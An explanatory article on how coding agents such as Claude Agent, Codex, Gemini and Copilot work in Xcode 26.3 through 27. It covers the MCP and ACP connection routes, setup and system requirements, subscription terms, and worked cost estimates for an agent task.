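# Coding agents in Xcode 26.3: using Claude Agent, Codex and the Model Context Protocol

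## What Xcode 26.3 changed and what came before it

Xcode is Apple's integrated development environment (IDE), which developers use to write, build and test apps for Apple devices and submit them to the App Store. Version 26.3, which Apple released in February 2026, added coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Agent and OpenAI's Codex can edit a project inside Xcode, build it, run its tests and correct their own errors from one request in ordinary language. Version 26.3 also lets agents that run outside Xcode use many of its functions.

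An app begins as a project containing source files, mostly in Apple's language Swift, plus images, settings and tests. Building the project turns the source into a program that a device can run. If the compiler finds an error, the build fails and Xcode lists what went wrong, and the developer edits the code and builds again. Xcode also shows live previews of parts of the interface, so the developer can check a layout without launching the whole app. Most of the changes in 26.3 let an agent carry out this cycle of editing, building and checking by itself.

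### Completion, chat and agents

Code completion in Xcode 16, which Apple announced in June 2024, predicts what a developer will type and suggests it at the cursor. The developer accepts or ignores each suggestion. According to Apple's *Xcode updates* (2026), the suggestions come from a model trained for Swift and Apple's software development kits (SDKs, the libraries through which an app uses the system), which takes function names and comments into account.

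In a chat, the developer writes a question or an instruction and the model replies with an explanation or new code. The model then does nothing until the developer writes again, so if the new code doesn't build, the developer has to tell it.

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Given a goal, the model can output a request for an action, such as reading a file or building the project. The surrounding software, which developers call a harness, carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then outputs another request or a final reply. The same model can serve as a chat partner or an agent, depending on which tools it has and whether a person or the harness returns the results.

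### What a tool call looks like

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets the harness discover and call the tools a program offers. Anthropic introduced it in the fall of 2024 and OpenAI adopted it the following year, according to Engadget's *Apple just made Xcode better for vibe coding*. The developer and blogger Blake Crosley explains that agents use MCP to call tools on other systems through requests and responses in JSON, a text format for labelled data. He counts 20 tools in Xcode 26.3 that agents can call this way.

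One of the tools, `DocumentationSearch`, searches Apple's documentation. An agent calls it by name with one required argument, `query`. For example, an agent writing code to show a weather forecast might search for "WeatherKit daily forecast" to learn how WeatherKit, Apple's weather service for apps, delivers one. According to a community reference on skills.sh, the tool returns titles, summaries and links, sometimes with matches from the transcripts of Apple's conference talks. The model then uses these results to write its code.

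After that the agent may call `BuildProject`. *Xcode 27 and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that this works better than running Apple's build command in a terminal because each error comes back as a separate record with a file path, a line number and a severity level, instead of as free text that the model has to interpret. The agent can go directly to the faulty line, change it and call `BuildProject` again. Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, publishes a list of these tools, which includes others that run the tests or capture a screenshot of a preview.

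### Swift Assist and Copilot's agent mode

Swift Assist was Apple's first attempt at a model that would write whole pieces of an app. Apple announced it with the predictive completion engine at its Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC) in June 2024 and promised it for "later this year" (MacRumors, *Apple Announced Swift Assist at WWDC 2024... So Where Is It?*, 2025). It was to run in Apple's cloud and generate code from plain-language requests. Apple shipped the completion engine, but by March 2025 Swift Assist had not appeared even in a beta and Apple's release notes did not mention it, as the developer Michael Tsai noted in *Whither Swift Assist?* (2025). Apple had announced neither a delay nor a cancellation.

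Some observers wondered whether the feature had ever worked. John Gruber (2025), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, could not remember seeing it live at a 2024 briefing and asked others who had been there. Two days later he added that Apple had demonstrated it at the conference and had shown it since under non-disclosure agreements. According to MacStories' *Swift Assist, Part Deux* (2025), Apple said at the 2024 briefing that Swift Assist could not change several files at once. That is a severe limit, because even a small app feature usually touches more than one file.

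Developers could use another company's coding agent with Xcode nine months before Xcode 26.3. On 19 May 2025 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, opened a public preview of agent mode in GitHub Copilot for Xcode, a separate app that works alongside Xcode and requires a Copilot license. Agent mode fits the definition of a coding agent. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot* (2025) describes an agent that analyzes the codebase, plans the steps, edits files, runs terminal commands and handles errors, after which the developer keeps or undoes each change.

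The preview also supported MCP, which let Copilot call tools from other programs that the developer had listed in a configuration file. Xcode itself offered no tools to call. An agent working from the terminal could presumably start a build with Apple's command-line program, but it had no official way to get the list of errors or a picture of an interface preview from the running copy of Xcode until Apple added one in 26.3.

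### The coding assistant in Xcode 26

In June 2025, Apple announced Xcode 26 with a coding assistant, a conversation pane in which developers talk to a large language model (Apple, 2025). The announcement did not use the name Swift Assist. ChatGPT was built in, and developers could make a limited number of requests a day without an account. They could also connect other providers with an API key (a code that identifies a paying customer of a model company) or run a model on their own Mac. A smaller menu, Coding Tools, offered common actions on selected code, such as explaining or documenting it.

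Claude took longer to get the same level of support. At first, developers needed an API key to use it. The seventh beta added sign-in with an existing paid Claude account and made GPT-5 the default for new ChatGPT conversations, according to Apple's notes, reposted on a developer forum as *Xcode 26 Beta 7 Release Notes*. By the general release in September, Apple listed ChatGPT and Claude accounts side by side, in a passage quoted in Tsai's *Xcode 26* (2025). Anthropic's *Claude is now generally available in Xcode* named Claude Sonnet 4 as the model subscribers received.

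This assistant was considerably more capable than the Swift Assist of 2024. In the conference talk *What's new in Xcode 26* (2025), an Apple engineer asked it to add ratings to the collections of landmarks in a sample app. The model could request more context from Xcode while preparing its answer, and Xcode applied the resulting edits automatically, saving a snapshot before each change so that the developer could undo it. The engineer then sent a second message asking for the rating to appear in the interface, and a third asking for the scale to go up to eleven stars. The assistant needed a new prompt for each step. When code failed to compile, the developer likewise had to click an option to generate a fix, which opened the assistant with the error as its subject.

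Anthropic later summed up Claude's role in this version as help with "individual, turn-by-turn requests". That seems a fair description, although the assistant could edit files as well as chat. It did not build the project to check whether its edits worked.

### One request, before and after

Apple demonstrates 26.3 with the same sample app, which makes the comparison easy. In the video *Meet agentic coding in Xcode*, the head of the Xcode team selects Claude Agent and asks it for weather data from WeatherKit and a seven-day forecast in Liquid Glass, the translucent design that Apple introduced in 2025.

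The agent looks through the project's files to find where the changes belong. It searches Apple's documentation for Liquid Glass because the request mentions it. It adds an entitlement, a permission that an app must declare before it can use WeatherKit. Then it writes code to fetch the data, a view for the current weather and the forecast overlay, and builds the project. The build fails, so the agent retrieves the errors and fixes the code. It finishes with a summary of its changes. Apple says the agent created three files and more than 400 lines of code in minutes.

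With the Xcode 26 assistant, the developer could have typed the same sentence, and the model might well have written much of the same code in its first reply. The developer would then have built the project, seen the failure and asked for a fix, perhaps repeatedly if one repair exposed another error. The developer would probably also have had to handle the entitlement and any check of how the forecast looked. In the video, Apple describes the change as the end of a "back and forth between you, Xcode, and the model".

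Apple chose the task for its own demonstration, so the demonstration shows how the agent works but is little evidence of how often it succeeds. Press accounts of the loop went further than the evidence. MacRumors' *Xcode 26.3 Lets AI Agents From Anthropic and OpenAI Build Apps Autonomously* described the agent as revising "until a project is perfect". Moren (2026), in *Apple announces Xcode 26.3 with agentic AI integration*, wrote more cautiously that the tools keep testing and fixing until the project builds. A successful build means that the compiler accepts the code, but the app could still show the forecast for the wrong city. Apple called the result "a great first draft".

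To make the loop possible, Apple gave the agents access to Xcode functions that developers had previously used themselves. Apple's *Xcode 26.3 unlocks the power of agentic coding* (2026), the announcement of 3 February, lists documentation search, the file structure, project settings, builds and captured previews. According to Apple's *Setting up coding intelligence*, an agent chosen in the coding assistant has these automatically, so a developer doesn't have to connect them one by one. Claude Agent runs on the same harness as Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for the terminal. Anthropic said that this brought over features such as plugins and subagents, which are helper agents that do part of a task for the main agent.

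Apple also made the tools available to external agents, such as Claude Code running in a terminal, which connect to Xcode through a small command-line program called mcpbridge. Xcode 26.3 kept the chat models, and Apple's documentation for later versions, *Coding intelligence*, still describes choosing either an agent or a plain model for a conversation.

### From release candidate to release

Apple announced Xcode 26.3 on 3 February 2026 and released it to developers the same day as a release candidate (RC), a possibly final version. MacRumors expected the general release within the next week or so, but it came 23 days after the RC.

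Tsai (2026), in *Xcode 26.3*, kept a dated log of the wait for the final version. On 19 February it was still unreleased, although Apple had already released a beta of its successor, 26.4. Xcode Releases, an account that tracks new versions, called this unusual but not unprecedented and thought the final build would probably match the release candidate. The next day Apple published a second release candidate.

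iClarified's *Apple Seeds Xcode 26.3 RC 2 With Claude 4.6 Support [Download]* (2026) reported that the second release candidate supported Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models and upgraded the Codex agent software to version 0.98.0. The model behind Codex changed as well. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith, whose posts Tsai quotes, complained on 19 February that Codex in Xcode was stuck on gpt-5.2-codex, and found a day later that the second candidate enabled gpt-5.3-codex. Apple had said that the agents would update automatically, but in this case users of the built-in Codex apparently had to wait for a new build of Xcode to use the newer model.

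Apple also fixed bugs that early users had encountered. Model providers that a developer had added manually could disappear between launches, the button that generates a fix could crash Xcode, and Codex could overwrite a developer's MCP settings when it started. The release notes also included a larger item, a permissions system for external agents, which Apple did not mark as new. Tsai found it by comparing the two sets of notes. The comparison shows when Apple documented the system, but some of it may already have been in the first build.

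The general release followed on 26 February through the Mac App Store. iClarified's *Apple Releases Xcode 26.3 With Autonomous AI Agents, Claude 4.6 Support [Download]* (2026) listed the same Claude and Codex versions as the second candidate, along with the earlier fixes and one for errors with image files. Reviews of "Xcode 26.3" from the first half of February describe the first candidate, which had an older Codex model and several bugs that Apple later fixed.

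### Why Apple did not wait for June

Apple normally presents large changes to its developer tools at WWDC, as it did with Swift Assist in 2024 and the coding assistant in 2025. The next conference was only four months away. Gruber, in a post Tsai quotes, found it "super-duper interesting" that Apple saw a need to release agents in February. Tsai added that Apple sent out the press release without waiting for a final version.

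The announcement doesn't explain the date, so commentators have inferred reasons for it. Jason Anthony Guy, a blogger whom Tsai also quotes, presumed that Apple wanted to capture some of the excitement around rival tools such as Cursor and Copilot. The iOS developer Jordan Morgan thought Apple had been preparing the release for longer. OpenAI had just released a Codex app for the Mac, and Morgan argued that Apple could not have put 26.3 together in response, citing the detailed instructions on Apple's frameworks that Xcode supplies to Codex.

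The two readings are compatible, since Apple may have worked on the integration for months and still chosen February because of the competition. Morgan's has somewhat more evidence, because MacRumors reported that Apple worked directly with Anthropic and OpenAI to configure their agents for Xcode, which is hard to do in a few days. The only evidence for Guy's is the timing. Troughton-Smith guessed that the gap between the first candidate and the App Store release came from Apple holding the final version back for the new Codex. The order of events fits that guess, but the bug fixes would explain a delay just as well.

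After the February release of Xcode 26.3, Apple presented Xcode 27 at its June 2026 conference, with what it called "extended agentic coding" (Apple, 2026).

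## Choosing an agent and a way to connect it

By November 2026, Google's Gemini had joined Claude Agent and Codex in Xcode's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot was in a beta, and developers could add agents that Apple doesn't list. The chat models from Xcode 26 are still available, including models that run on the developer's own Mac. How a model connects to Xcode matters at least as much as who made it, because the connection determines whether the model can build and test the app.

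### The routes

A built-in agent takes the least work. Xcode downloads it, runs it and shows the conversation in the coding assistant. The agent can build and test the app from the start, but the developer depends on Apple for new versions. In November, for example, one user had Codex 0.140.0 in Xcode and 0.166.0 in Terminal. A built-in agent suits someone who works mainly in Xcode and already has an account with one of the listed companies.

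An external agent runs in Terminal or another editor and calls Xcode's tools over MCP. It needs Xcode 26.3 or later, with the project open. According to *Xcode*, the setup guide for the coding agent Devin, the agent then has most of a built-in agent's functions, including builds, tests and previews. It also keeps its own commands and settings. The conversation takes place outside Xcode, though, which is awkward for anyone who wants to follow the changes there. This option makes most sense for developers who already have an agent set up the way they like.

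In the forum thread *How can I use private AI agents in Xcode 26.3?*, two developers reported errors about the format of the tools' output when they tried to connect an agent called OpenCode. One suspected a fault in OpenCode but wasn't sure.

The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) lets Xcode run an agent that someone else made, whereas MCP lets an agent call functions in Xcode. The developer installs the agent on the Mac, clicks Add an Agent in Xcode's Intelligence settings and enters the path to the program. Xcode then starts the program in the background and exchanges JSON messages with it, and the conversation appears in the coding assistant. The agent automatically gets Xcode's building and testing functions, as a built-in one does.

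Some of Devin's features are unavailable when it runs inside Xcode. The developer can't switch its model from Xcode's interface and has to set it in the agent's launch arguments or configuration. Devin's slash commands (shortcuts typed into the conversation) are missing, and some richer interactions work only in the terminal version.

Setting up an ACP agent can also take some patience. In the thread *Xcode copilot agent*, several developers added GitHub Copilot's command-line agent to Xcode 26.6 or the Xcode 27 beta and got only communication errors. One fixed the problem by signing in again from Terminal and launching Copilot with `--acp` as the only argument. Another, who had an Enterprise subscription, still needed a small script that loaded the usual Terminal settings first. ACP suits developers who want a particular agent in Xcode and don't mind troubleshooting the setup.

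A chat model is enough for explaining unfamiliar code or making a contained edit. Apple lists ChatGPT and Claude, and developers can add any other provider that supports the Chat Completions API, a common format for requests to language models. The provider must also have a second address where Xcode can fetch its list of models. Apple says agents can build and test the app but doesn't say this of chat models, so developers will probably have to do both themselves.

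Xcode treats a model on the developer's own Mac as another chat provider. The developer runs the model in a server program such as LM Studio, selects Locally Hosted in the settings and enters a port number. As a chat provider, a model connected this way can propose code, but unlike an agent, it doesn't build the project, read the errors and try again.

Speed can also be a problem. A developer on Apple's forum reported in October that Xcode closed the connection to a local model after five minutes, when the model had processed 88 percent of the prompt. The developer couldn't find a setting to extend the limit. Requests that include many files are presumably the most likely to reach it. Another developer, who can't use cloud providers, was "generally pretty satisfied" with a local model and wanted to know what was missing.

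| Situation | Route | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Works mostly in Xcode, has an account with a listed company | Built-in agent | Apple controls when new versions arrive |
| Already uses an agent in Terminal or another editor | External agent over MCP | Conversation is outside Xcode |
| Wants an unlisted agent inside Xcode | ACP, from Xcode 26.6 | More setup, some agent features missing |
| Wants explanations or small edits | Chat model | Developer builds and tests |
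| May not send code to a cloud model | Local chat model, or an external agent running a local model | Chat has no build loop; the agent takes more setup |

### Claude Agent or Codex

Xcode gives Claude Agent and Codex the same tools, and Apple's setup steps are the same for both. Any difference between them has to come from the models and the software each company wraps around its model.

Besides subagents and plugins, Anthropic lists background tasks, which let a long job run while Claude Agent does something else. Apple's setup page doesn't say whether Codex has equivalents inside Xcode. The bug report about Codex 0.140.0 mentions but doesn't describe a workflow called Pursue Goal, which had worked in Xcode until the agent stopped responding properly.

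Claude Agent has the longer list of documented features, but I would not read much into that. The list comes from Anthropic's own announcement, and a feature that Apple leaves out of a setup page may still exist. Plug-ins are also less of a difference since Xcode 27, because Apple added its own. Developers can use them to give Xcode extra skills (reusable instructions for an agent) and connect outside tools over MCP.

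Both agents read a configuration file, `settings.json` for Claude Agent and `config.toml` for Codex. The Codex file contains instructions from Apple, including notes on Foundation Models, Apple's framework for using language models in apps, according to the Jordan Morgan post that Tsai quotes. A developer can use Claude Agent's file to send the agent's requests to another company's model.

Settings outside Xcode's menu can override the model chosen there. One user left Claude Agent on "Default" without realizing that an environment variable, a setting that programs inherit from the system, selected the best available model. The agent used Claude Fable, which the menu didn't offer, and exhausted a five-hour allowance in two minutes. With Codex, the user with version 0.140.0 named a newer model in `config.toml`, and the service rejected it, although the model worked with the same account in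 Terminal.

The documentation gives no strong reason to prefer either agent for ordinary editing, building and fixing. A developer who already pays for one may as well start with that one. The coding assistant lets the developer pick an agent for each new conversation, so anyone with both accounts can give both agents the same task and compare the results.

### How the choice widened

Apple announced Google's Gemini agent as part of Xcode 27 on 8 June 2026, and beta users had it within days. Developers on the general release got it on 25 June with Xcode 26.6 (Hall, 2026, *Apple adds Google Gemini coding assistant in Xcode 26.6 update*). Google says the agent can review code, fix bugs and build features in several steps, much like Claude Agent and Codex.

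Gemini's weak point so far is its limited choice of models. Xcode runs it through Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, and users complained in the summer that the version in Xcode couldn't use the newer Gemini models. One poster in the thread *Getting Gemini 3.5 or 3.6 Flash to work with Xcode 27 Beta* argued that Google had all but stopped developing Gemini CLI and wanted developers to move to Antigravity, another Google product. The poster cited slow or shelved requests for model support, which are better evidence that Gemini CLI is a low priority than that Google plans to move developers off it. Anyone choosing Gemini should check which models Xcode offers before paying for it.

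Sources disagree about when Xcode first accepted agents over ACP. Mendes, in *Xcode 27 expands agentic coding toolset with Gemini integration*, wrote that version 26.3 already had an "Add an Agent…" option. But Apple's release notes for 26.6, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Xcode 26.6*, list support for the protocol as an addition. Apple's summary of the February changes mentions only the OpenAI and Anthropic agents and Apple's MCP service.

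Users' experience fits the release notes. The developer who wanted to connect OpenCode to Xcode 26.3 could not find an option for it, and Devin's guide lists 26.6 as the minimum version for ACP and 26.3 for MCP. Mendes may have been thinking of the button for adding a chat provider, which was in the same settings in 26.3. Xcode 26.6 was the first general release to support ACP, slightly after the Xcode 27 beta, which was announced with ACP support on 8 June.

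Xcode 27 reached general release in September. Its agents can plan a task with the developer before starting, and can operate the simulated iPhone or iPad used to test an app. Xcode 27 runs only on Macs with Apple's own chips, and Tsai (2026), in *Xcode 27*, quotes a requirement of macOS 26.6 or later. Xcode 26.6 needs only macOS 26.2 and already has Gemini and ACP, so developers who can't upgrade yet have the same choice of agents, except for Copilot.

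Intel Macs can't run Xcode 27, and according to a forum post from September, Xcode 26 downloads only the Apple silicon versions of its built-in agents. The agent can't start on an Intel Mac, so sign-in fails without an explanation. The poster got around this by replacing the agent's program file by hand, but using an external agent with an Intel version is probably easier.

Copilot support came last, and MacRumors' *Apple Releases Xcode 27.3 Beta With Three New Features* (2026) dates the first beta that included it to Tuesday 3 November. That was days after Xcode 27.2, which Tsai (2026) covered in *Xcode 27.2* on 30 October. On 4 November, GitHub (2026) announced the integration as a public preview, open to every Copilot plan on Macs with macOS 26.6 or later.

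GitHub is also keeping its older extension, a separate app that brought agent mode to Xcode users in 2025. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot for Xcode* (2025) announced custom agents for it that November. A Copilot subscriber can use the extension, add Copilot's command-line agent over ACP, or try the built-in version in the beta. One developer removed an ACP configuration to make way for the built-in version, but couldn't start a conversation in either of the first two betas, even though Xcode showed the account as signed in and listed the models. It seems sensible to keep an existing setup until the new one has answered a prompt.

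### Regions and employers

Apple says that developers can turn on Claude or ChatGPT "where available", so location can limit the choice of agent. In August, before Copilot arrived, a developer in Hong Kong wrote on the forum that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services there, which left Gemini as the only built-in agent. The Gemini models available then were either expensive or dated for the work.

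ACP may help in such a region, but only if the company behind the added agent serves it. A local model doesn't have this restriction. Claude Agent and Codex may also be missing from the settings for reasons unrelated to region. They disappeared for one user after an upgrade, and a reply in *Xcode 26.6 no longer shows the built-in Agents* said to download them again from another settings page.

A company that manages its Macs centrally can turn off the coding assistant with the `CodingAssistantAllowExternalIntegrations` setting. Apple doesn't mention external agents in its description of the setting, so a developer at such a company should ask before connecting one over MCP.

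Other employers allow AI but forbid public cloud services. The developer who asked about private agents worked on proprietary code and could use only private services, which ran the models MiniMax M2.1 and GLM 4.7. The developer kept Claude Agent but changed the model behind it. This involved authorizing the agent with an Anthropic API key, entering the private service in `settings.json`, copying that file into Xcode's folder for Claude Agent and restarting Xcode. The agent then ran with the private model and could still use the build loop, which a chat provider lacks.

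With some tuning, the same method works with a model running on the developer's own Mac. A later post in the thread passed on advice to turn off a header that Claude Agent adds to its requests, because it can make a local server discard its saved work and process the whole prompt again, which is slow on a single machine. The poster's settings also turned off usage reporting and other nonessential traffic. This matters to a cautious employer because changing the model doesn't by itself stop the agent software from contacting its maker.

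Some developers instead connect Xcode to the model through a proxy, a program that translates between the two. One wrote a proxy to reach Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, and published the source code. Another participant warned against installing a ready-made proxy whose code nobody can inspect. This is sound advice, because the proxy will handle all of a company's source code.

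In the thread, Apple suggested running Claude Code with a local model through Ollama or LM Studio, and linked to the instructions for giving external agents access to Xcode. Together these should let an agent build and test without a cloud model, although nobody in the thread described doing exactly that. This setup may also be the best option on a network with no internet connection. According to a post on Apple's forum, a developer on such a network copied Claude Agent's files into the correct folder by hand, but Xcode still didn't recognize it.

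## Installing an agent, signing in and paying for it

MacRumors described adding an agent to Xcode as a single click. That is nearly true on a supported Mac, although the developer also needs an account with the agent's maker and should check which model the agent will use. The whole procedure, which includes Apple's own instructions for installing and signing in, goes like this:

1. Choose About This Mac from the Apple menu. The Mac needs an Apple chip, plus macOS 26.2 or later for an agent in Xcode 26, or macOS 26.6 or later for Xcode 27.
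2. In Xcode, choose Xcode > Settings and select Intelligence in the sidebar.
3. Under Agents, click Get next to the agent, then click Install.
4. In the agent's settings, click the More button (…) in the Account row and sign in, or enter an API key.
5. Check the Model row just below and pick a model.
6. Start a new conversation with the agent and send a trivial prompt, such as "Reply with exactly OK."

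The test prompt comes from a developer who reported a Codex fault on Apple's forum in November 2026. A correct answer shows that the account, the model and the connection all work, and it uses very little of the allowance. It's important to select the agent rather than the same company's chat model, because the two sign in separately. In the November case, ChatGPT worked in Xcode but Codex failed on every prompt.

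An agent that replies "OK" may still be unable to use Xcode's tools. A sensible second test is to ask it to build the project and list any errors without changing anything. If the first prompt fails, the cause may be an expired login or a model that the account can't use, so reinstalling Xcode is rarely the best first step.

### The macOS version and the processor

Xcode 26.3 installs on macOS 15.6, but its agents don't run there. In the forum thread *xcode 26.3 codex and claude agent greyed out*, a developer with paid Claude and ChatGPT accounts could not click the Get button for either agent, although Claude's chat model worked. The Mac had a suitable chip, an M3 Pro, but ran macOS 26.0. The reply explained that the agent features need at least macOS 26.2.

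Using an external agent doesn't avoid the requirement. Another developer tried to start mcpbridge, the program that connects outside agents to Xcode, on an Intel Mac with macOS 15.7.4, and it crashed immediately. The same command worked on an M1 Mac with macOS 26.3, so the developer asked whether the processor was to blame in *Does Xcode 26.3's official MCP Server require Apple Silicon?* An Apple product manager answered only that agent features need macOS 26.2 or above. The error message supports that answer, since mcpbridge had failed to find a function in one of macOS's frameworks.

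| Xcode version | Installs on | Built-in agents need |
|---|---|---|
| 26.3 | macOS 15.6 or later | macOS 26.2 or later and Apple silicon |
| 26.6 | macOS 26.2 or later | macOS 26.2 or later and Apple silicon |
| 27 | macOS 26.6 or later, Apple silicon only | The same |

A developer who tried the macOS 27 beta found that Xcode 26.5 and 26.6 no longer opened normally, according to *Xcode 26.6 icon no-entry, will not launch on M1 MacOS 27.0*. In September another developer, whom Tsai quotes, complained that Apple wouldn't let him run Xcode 26 on macOS 27 to check a build error. Anyone who still needs both versions of Xcode should probably stay on macOS 26.6 or 26.7 for now.

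Xcode 26 runs on Intel Macs, but Apple's *What's new in Xcode* states that coding intelligence requires Apple silicon. The agents that Xcode downloads can't run on an Intel Mac, so Xcode still shows "Not Signed In" after the website confirms the login.

The developer who traced this fault posted a way to check for it in Terminal:

`file ~/Library/Developer/Xcode/CodingAssistant/Agents/claude/*/claude`

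If the result contains `arm64` on an Intel Mac, Xcode has downloaded a version that can't run on it. The same developer replaced it by hand. The `Info.plist` file beside the program contains the download address, and changing `darwin-arm64` to `darwin-x64` there gives the address of the Intel version of Claude Agent. The Intel version of Codex is on GitHub under the matching release. The developer then made the new file executable with `chmod 755`, entered its SHA-512 checksum in `Info.plist` and restarted Xcode.

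This repair may not last, because an Xcode update can download the wrong version again. The repair also replaces the checksum that Xcode uses to verify the file, so it's only safe with a file from Anthropic or OpenAI. The poster hoped Apple would fix how Xcode detects the processor. That seems unlikely, given Apple's stated requirement and the end of support for Intel Macs, which is in the Xcode 27 release notes quoted in *Xcode 27 for Intel Macs*.

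### Who bills the developer

Apple provides the connection between Xcode and the agent, and Anthropic or OpenAI charges for the model. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple announces agentic coding in Xcode with Claude Agent and Codex integration*, developers can either sign in with their account or enter an API key. Signing in uses their subscription's allowance. With an API key, they pay for each token, the unit in which model companies count text. MacRumors mentioned only the second arrangement at launch, writing that developers would pay "fees based on API usage".

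Under Anthropic's usual conditions, set out in *Legal and compliance*, a company that builds Claude Code into its product may not pay for its users' Claude usage or resell it. Users sign in with their own credentials, and Anthropic bills them directly. Apple may have negotiated different terms, but Xcode appears to work this way. OpenAI applies its ordinary ChatGPT terms when someone signs in to Codex with a ChatGPT account. Anthropic or OpenAI, not Apple, is therefore the company to ask about a charge or a limit, even when the limit appears as an error in Xcode.

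### Which subscriptions work in Xcode

According to Anthropic's *Claude in Xcode*, the integration works with every plan that includes Claude Code. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude in Xcode* lists the Pro and Max plans for individuals, plus premium seats on Team and Enterprise plans, but it is somewhat out of date and still describes the chat assistant of 2025.

Claude Agent in Xcode runs on the Claude Agent SDK, so its current terms are in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*. Anthropic had planned to change how SDK use counts toward subscriptions, but paused the change on 15 June 2026. According to an update of 7 October, SDK use by anyone signed in with a Claude plan still counts toward the plan's normal limits. Pro and Max therefore cover Claude Agent in Xcode. Ultra, a newer plan above Max, almost certainly does too, since Anthropic's terms mention its limits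 for Claude Code and the Agent SDK. Team and Enterprise members may want to check that their seat includes Claude Code.

The October update also added monthly API credits to the Max, Ultra and Team plans. These are separate from the normal allowance, and an agent uses them only when it runs with an API key from the linked developer account. A Max subscriber who signs in to Xcode in the usual way won't use them. Entering that API key in Xcode should make the credits available, although Anthropic doesn't mention Xcode in the update.

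Codex, by contrast, comes with every ChatGPT plan, even Free and the low-cost Go plan, according to OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan*. Free and Go leave out Codex Cloud, which runs tasks on OpenAI's computers, but the agent in Xcode runs on the developer's Mac. OpenAI doesn't list Xcode among the places where the allowance applies, but the developer who reported the November fault had previously run Codex in Xcode with the same ChatGPT Pro account. A free account is probably enough to try the agent, but not for regular work.

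IntuitionLabs' *Claude Subscription Plans & Pricing 2026*, updated on 3 December 2026, lists Claude Pro at $20 a month, Max at $100 and Ultra at $200. In May, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed Go at $8, Plus at $20 and Pro at $100 or $200.

### Subscription or API key

A subscription has a predictable price, but it is hard to know how much work it will cover. Claude plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly, and use in Xcode counts toward the same limits as ordinary chats with Claude. After a long morning conversation in the Claude app, a developer may find that the agent in Xcode stops early in the afternoon. Codex similarly shares its allowance with several other OpenAI products, including ChatGPT for Excel.

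These limits are hard to plan around. By OpenAI's estimate, a Plus subscriber in May 2026 could send between 15 and 80 messages to GPT-5.5 in five hours, depending on the size and complexity of the tasks. OpenAI has since changed its models and limits, but a message that asks for a new button still uses far less of the allowance than one that has the agent rewrite the networking code and run every test.

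API keys have no five-hour allowance. OpenAI instead limits API customers by requests and tokens per minute, with higher limits for organizations that use more (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI's Two Worlds*). A developer can keep working all day, but the monthly bill has no natural upper limit, so it is worth setting a spending limit with the provider before starting a long task.

The two kinds of login can also offer different models. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex for people who sign in with ChatGPT, but kept it for those with an API key. In May, OpenAI warned that new models could reach API users later than ChatGPT users. An API key is therefore better for a team that wants to keep an older model for a while, and a subscription may be better for someone who wants the latest one.

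When a developer reaches the usage limit, OpenAI lets Codex continue its current turn, within fair-use limits. After that, the developer can wait, upgrade or, on eligible plans, buy credits. Claude normally shows a message asking the user to try again later, but if the user has turned on usage credits, it keeps working and Anthropic charges for the extra use. The newsletter *Working with Claude* describes a session with Fable 5, part of Anthropic's most expensive model line, that passed the five-hour limit unnoticed and used more than €20 of credits in the next five minutes. It recommends setting a monthly cap or leaving credits off when working with Fable.

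Sharing one person's subscription is a bad idea for teams because Anthropic intends subscription logins for the people who bought them. A company may give its own staff an API key, provided that it pays for the usage under its own agreement and doesn't resell it. All the charges then go on one bill, but the company may find it harder to see who spent what if everyone uses the same key.

OpenAI's team plans fall somewhere between a subscription and an API key. Under OpenAI's *Codex rate card*, a standard ChatGPT Business seat uses its included allowance first and can then use credits that the customer has bought for its whole team. A Codex-only seat uses credits from the first task. Enterprise customers with flexible pricing have no fixed limits. OpenAI says Codex costs about $100–$200 per developer per month on average, but this varies widely.

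A developer who uses an agent most days will probably prefer a subscription. An API key suits an occasional user or a company that wants to pay by the token.

### What one task might cost

Most of an agent's bill is for input. The model has no memory between calls, so each call resends the conversation so far, including the instructions, the code the agent has read and the errors from earlier builds. Providers cache the input that the model has already processed and charge much less to read it again.

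Suppose an agent adds a medium-sized feature under these assumptions:

- It makes 25 model calls.
- Each call contains 50,000 input tokens on average, or 1,250,000 in total.
- The model reads 90 percent of the input from the cache, which leaves 1,125,000 cached tokens and 125,000 new ones.
- It produces 20,000 output tokens over the whole task.

These quantities are illustrative and don't come from a measured task in Xcode. With prices in dollars per million tokens, the formula is:

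**Cost = (new input × input price + cached input × cache-read price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000**

Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of October 2026, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 for input, $0.20 for a cache read and $20 for output. New input costs $5 instead of $4 if the agent writes it to a five-minute cache, which it has to do before it can read it back cheaply. The example uses the $5 price for all the new input:

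(125,000 × $5 + 1,125,000 × $0.20 + 20,000 × $20) ÷ 1,000,000 = **$1.25**

The same calculation uses $2.50, $0.20 and $10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and $2, $0.10 and $10 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card (Enterprise token-based pricing)* lists the GPT-6.2 Sol prices.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.63 | $0.23 | $0.40 | $1.25 |
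| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.31 | $0.23 | $0.20 | $0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.25 | $0.11 | $0.20 | $0.56 |

The parts may not add up exactly to the totals because of rounding. The totals don't show which model is the best value, since a cheaper model might need more calls to finish the same feature. Someone using GPT-6.2 Sol with an API key may pay slightly more than the table shows, because OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list includes a charge for writing to the cache. Codex on a credit plan has no such charge.

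OpenAI's credit prices offer a rough check on the assumptions. GPT-6.2 Sol costs 50 credits per million new input tokens, 2.5 for cached input and 250 for output, so the example comes to about 14 credits. OpenAI says a typical Codex task with this model uses 2 to 15 credits, which puts the example near the top of that range, and many everyday requests should cost less.

Caching makes the biggest difference to the cost. Without it, the Opus task would cost $5.40 instead of $1.25. If the developer spends ten minutes reading the changes, the five-minute cache expires and the next call has to process all 50,000 tokens again, at a cost of about 25 cents. A normal call in the example costs just over 3 cents before output. Anthropic also offers a one-hour cache, but writing to it costs $8 per million tokens with Opus 5.5.

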